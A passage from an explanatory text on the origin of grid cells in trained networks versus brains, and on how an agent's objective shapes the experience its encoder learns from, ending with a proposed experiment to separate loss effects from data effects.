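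The argument continued through several replies. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), reviewing the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, don't think sensitivity to settings is fatal, because the brain might use the right settings. They see a more serious problem in the rings of suppression, which fit recordings of place cells less well than simple spots do.

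Dorrell and Whittington still think path integration explains an important part of the pattern. Real grid cells come in modules, groups whose lattices are shifted copies of one another. Within a module, the active cell and the direction of a step determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is. Models that only encode position efficiently can produce hexagons, but not these shifted copies. Models can produce several modules if they combine path integration with an accurate code for position and with biological constraints, such as keeping firing rates low and non-negative. On this account, neither the task nor the constraints would be enough alone.

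### How an agent's objective changes its data

An agent's objective also affects its representation through the experience it collects. Suppose an agent lives in a forest with a river, and its predictor makes one extra unit of error on each step at the river if it ignores the current. Ignoring the current adds 0.5 to the average error if the agent spends half its time at the river, but only 0.01 if a reward for fruit keeps it away from the river 99% of the time. The predictor has the same architecture and loss in both cases, but the pressure to represent the current is 50 times weaker in the second.

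Earlier examples include the corridor agents, which rarely reached the door without the key, and the agents in Pendharkar's study, whose choices determined whether inverse dynamics kept the relevant bit. The agents that faced the robot predator explored much less of the arena than the mice, so an encoder trained on their experience would have learned little about the places they missed.

The rodent comparison removes most of this effect by design. The other networks learned from images that a reward-seeking animal had produced, so the study measures what different training methods extract from similar experience. A curiosity-driven agent would probably have collected different images, and its encoder might have differed more from the rodent's.

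Researchers could separate the effects of the loss and the data by recording the experience of a reward-seeking agent and a curious one, then training identical encoders on each recording, once with reward prediction and once with latent prediction. Differences between encoders trained on the same recording would come from the loss, and differences between encoders trained with the same loss would come from the behaviour that produced the data. Agents that keep learning would need a further test, because each improvement in the policy changes what they see next.
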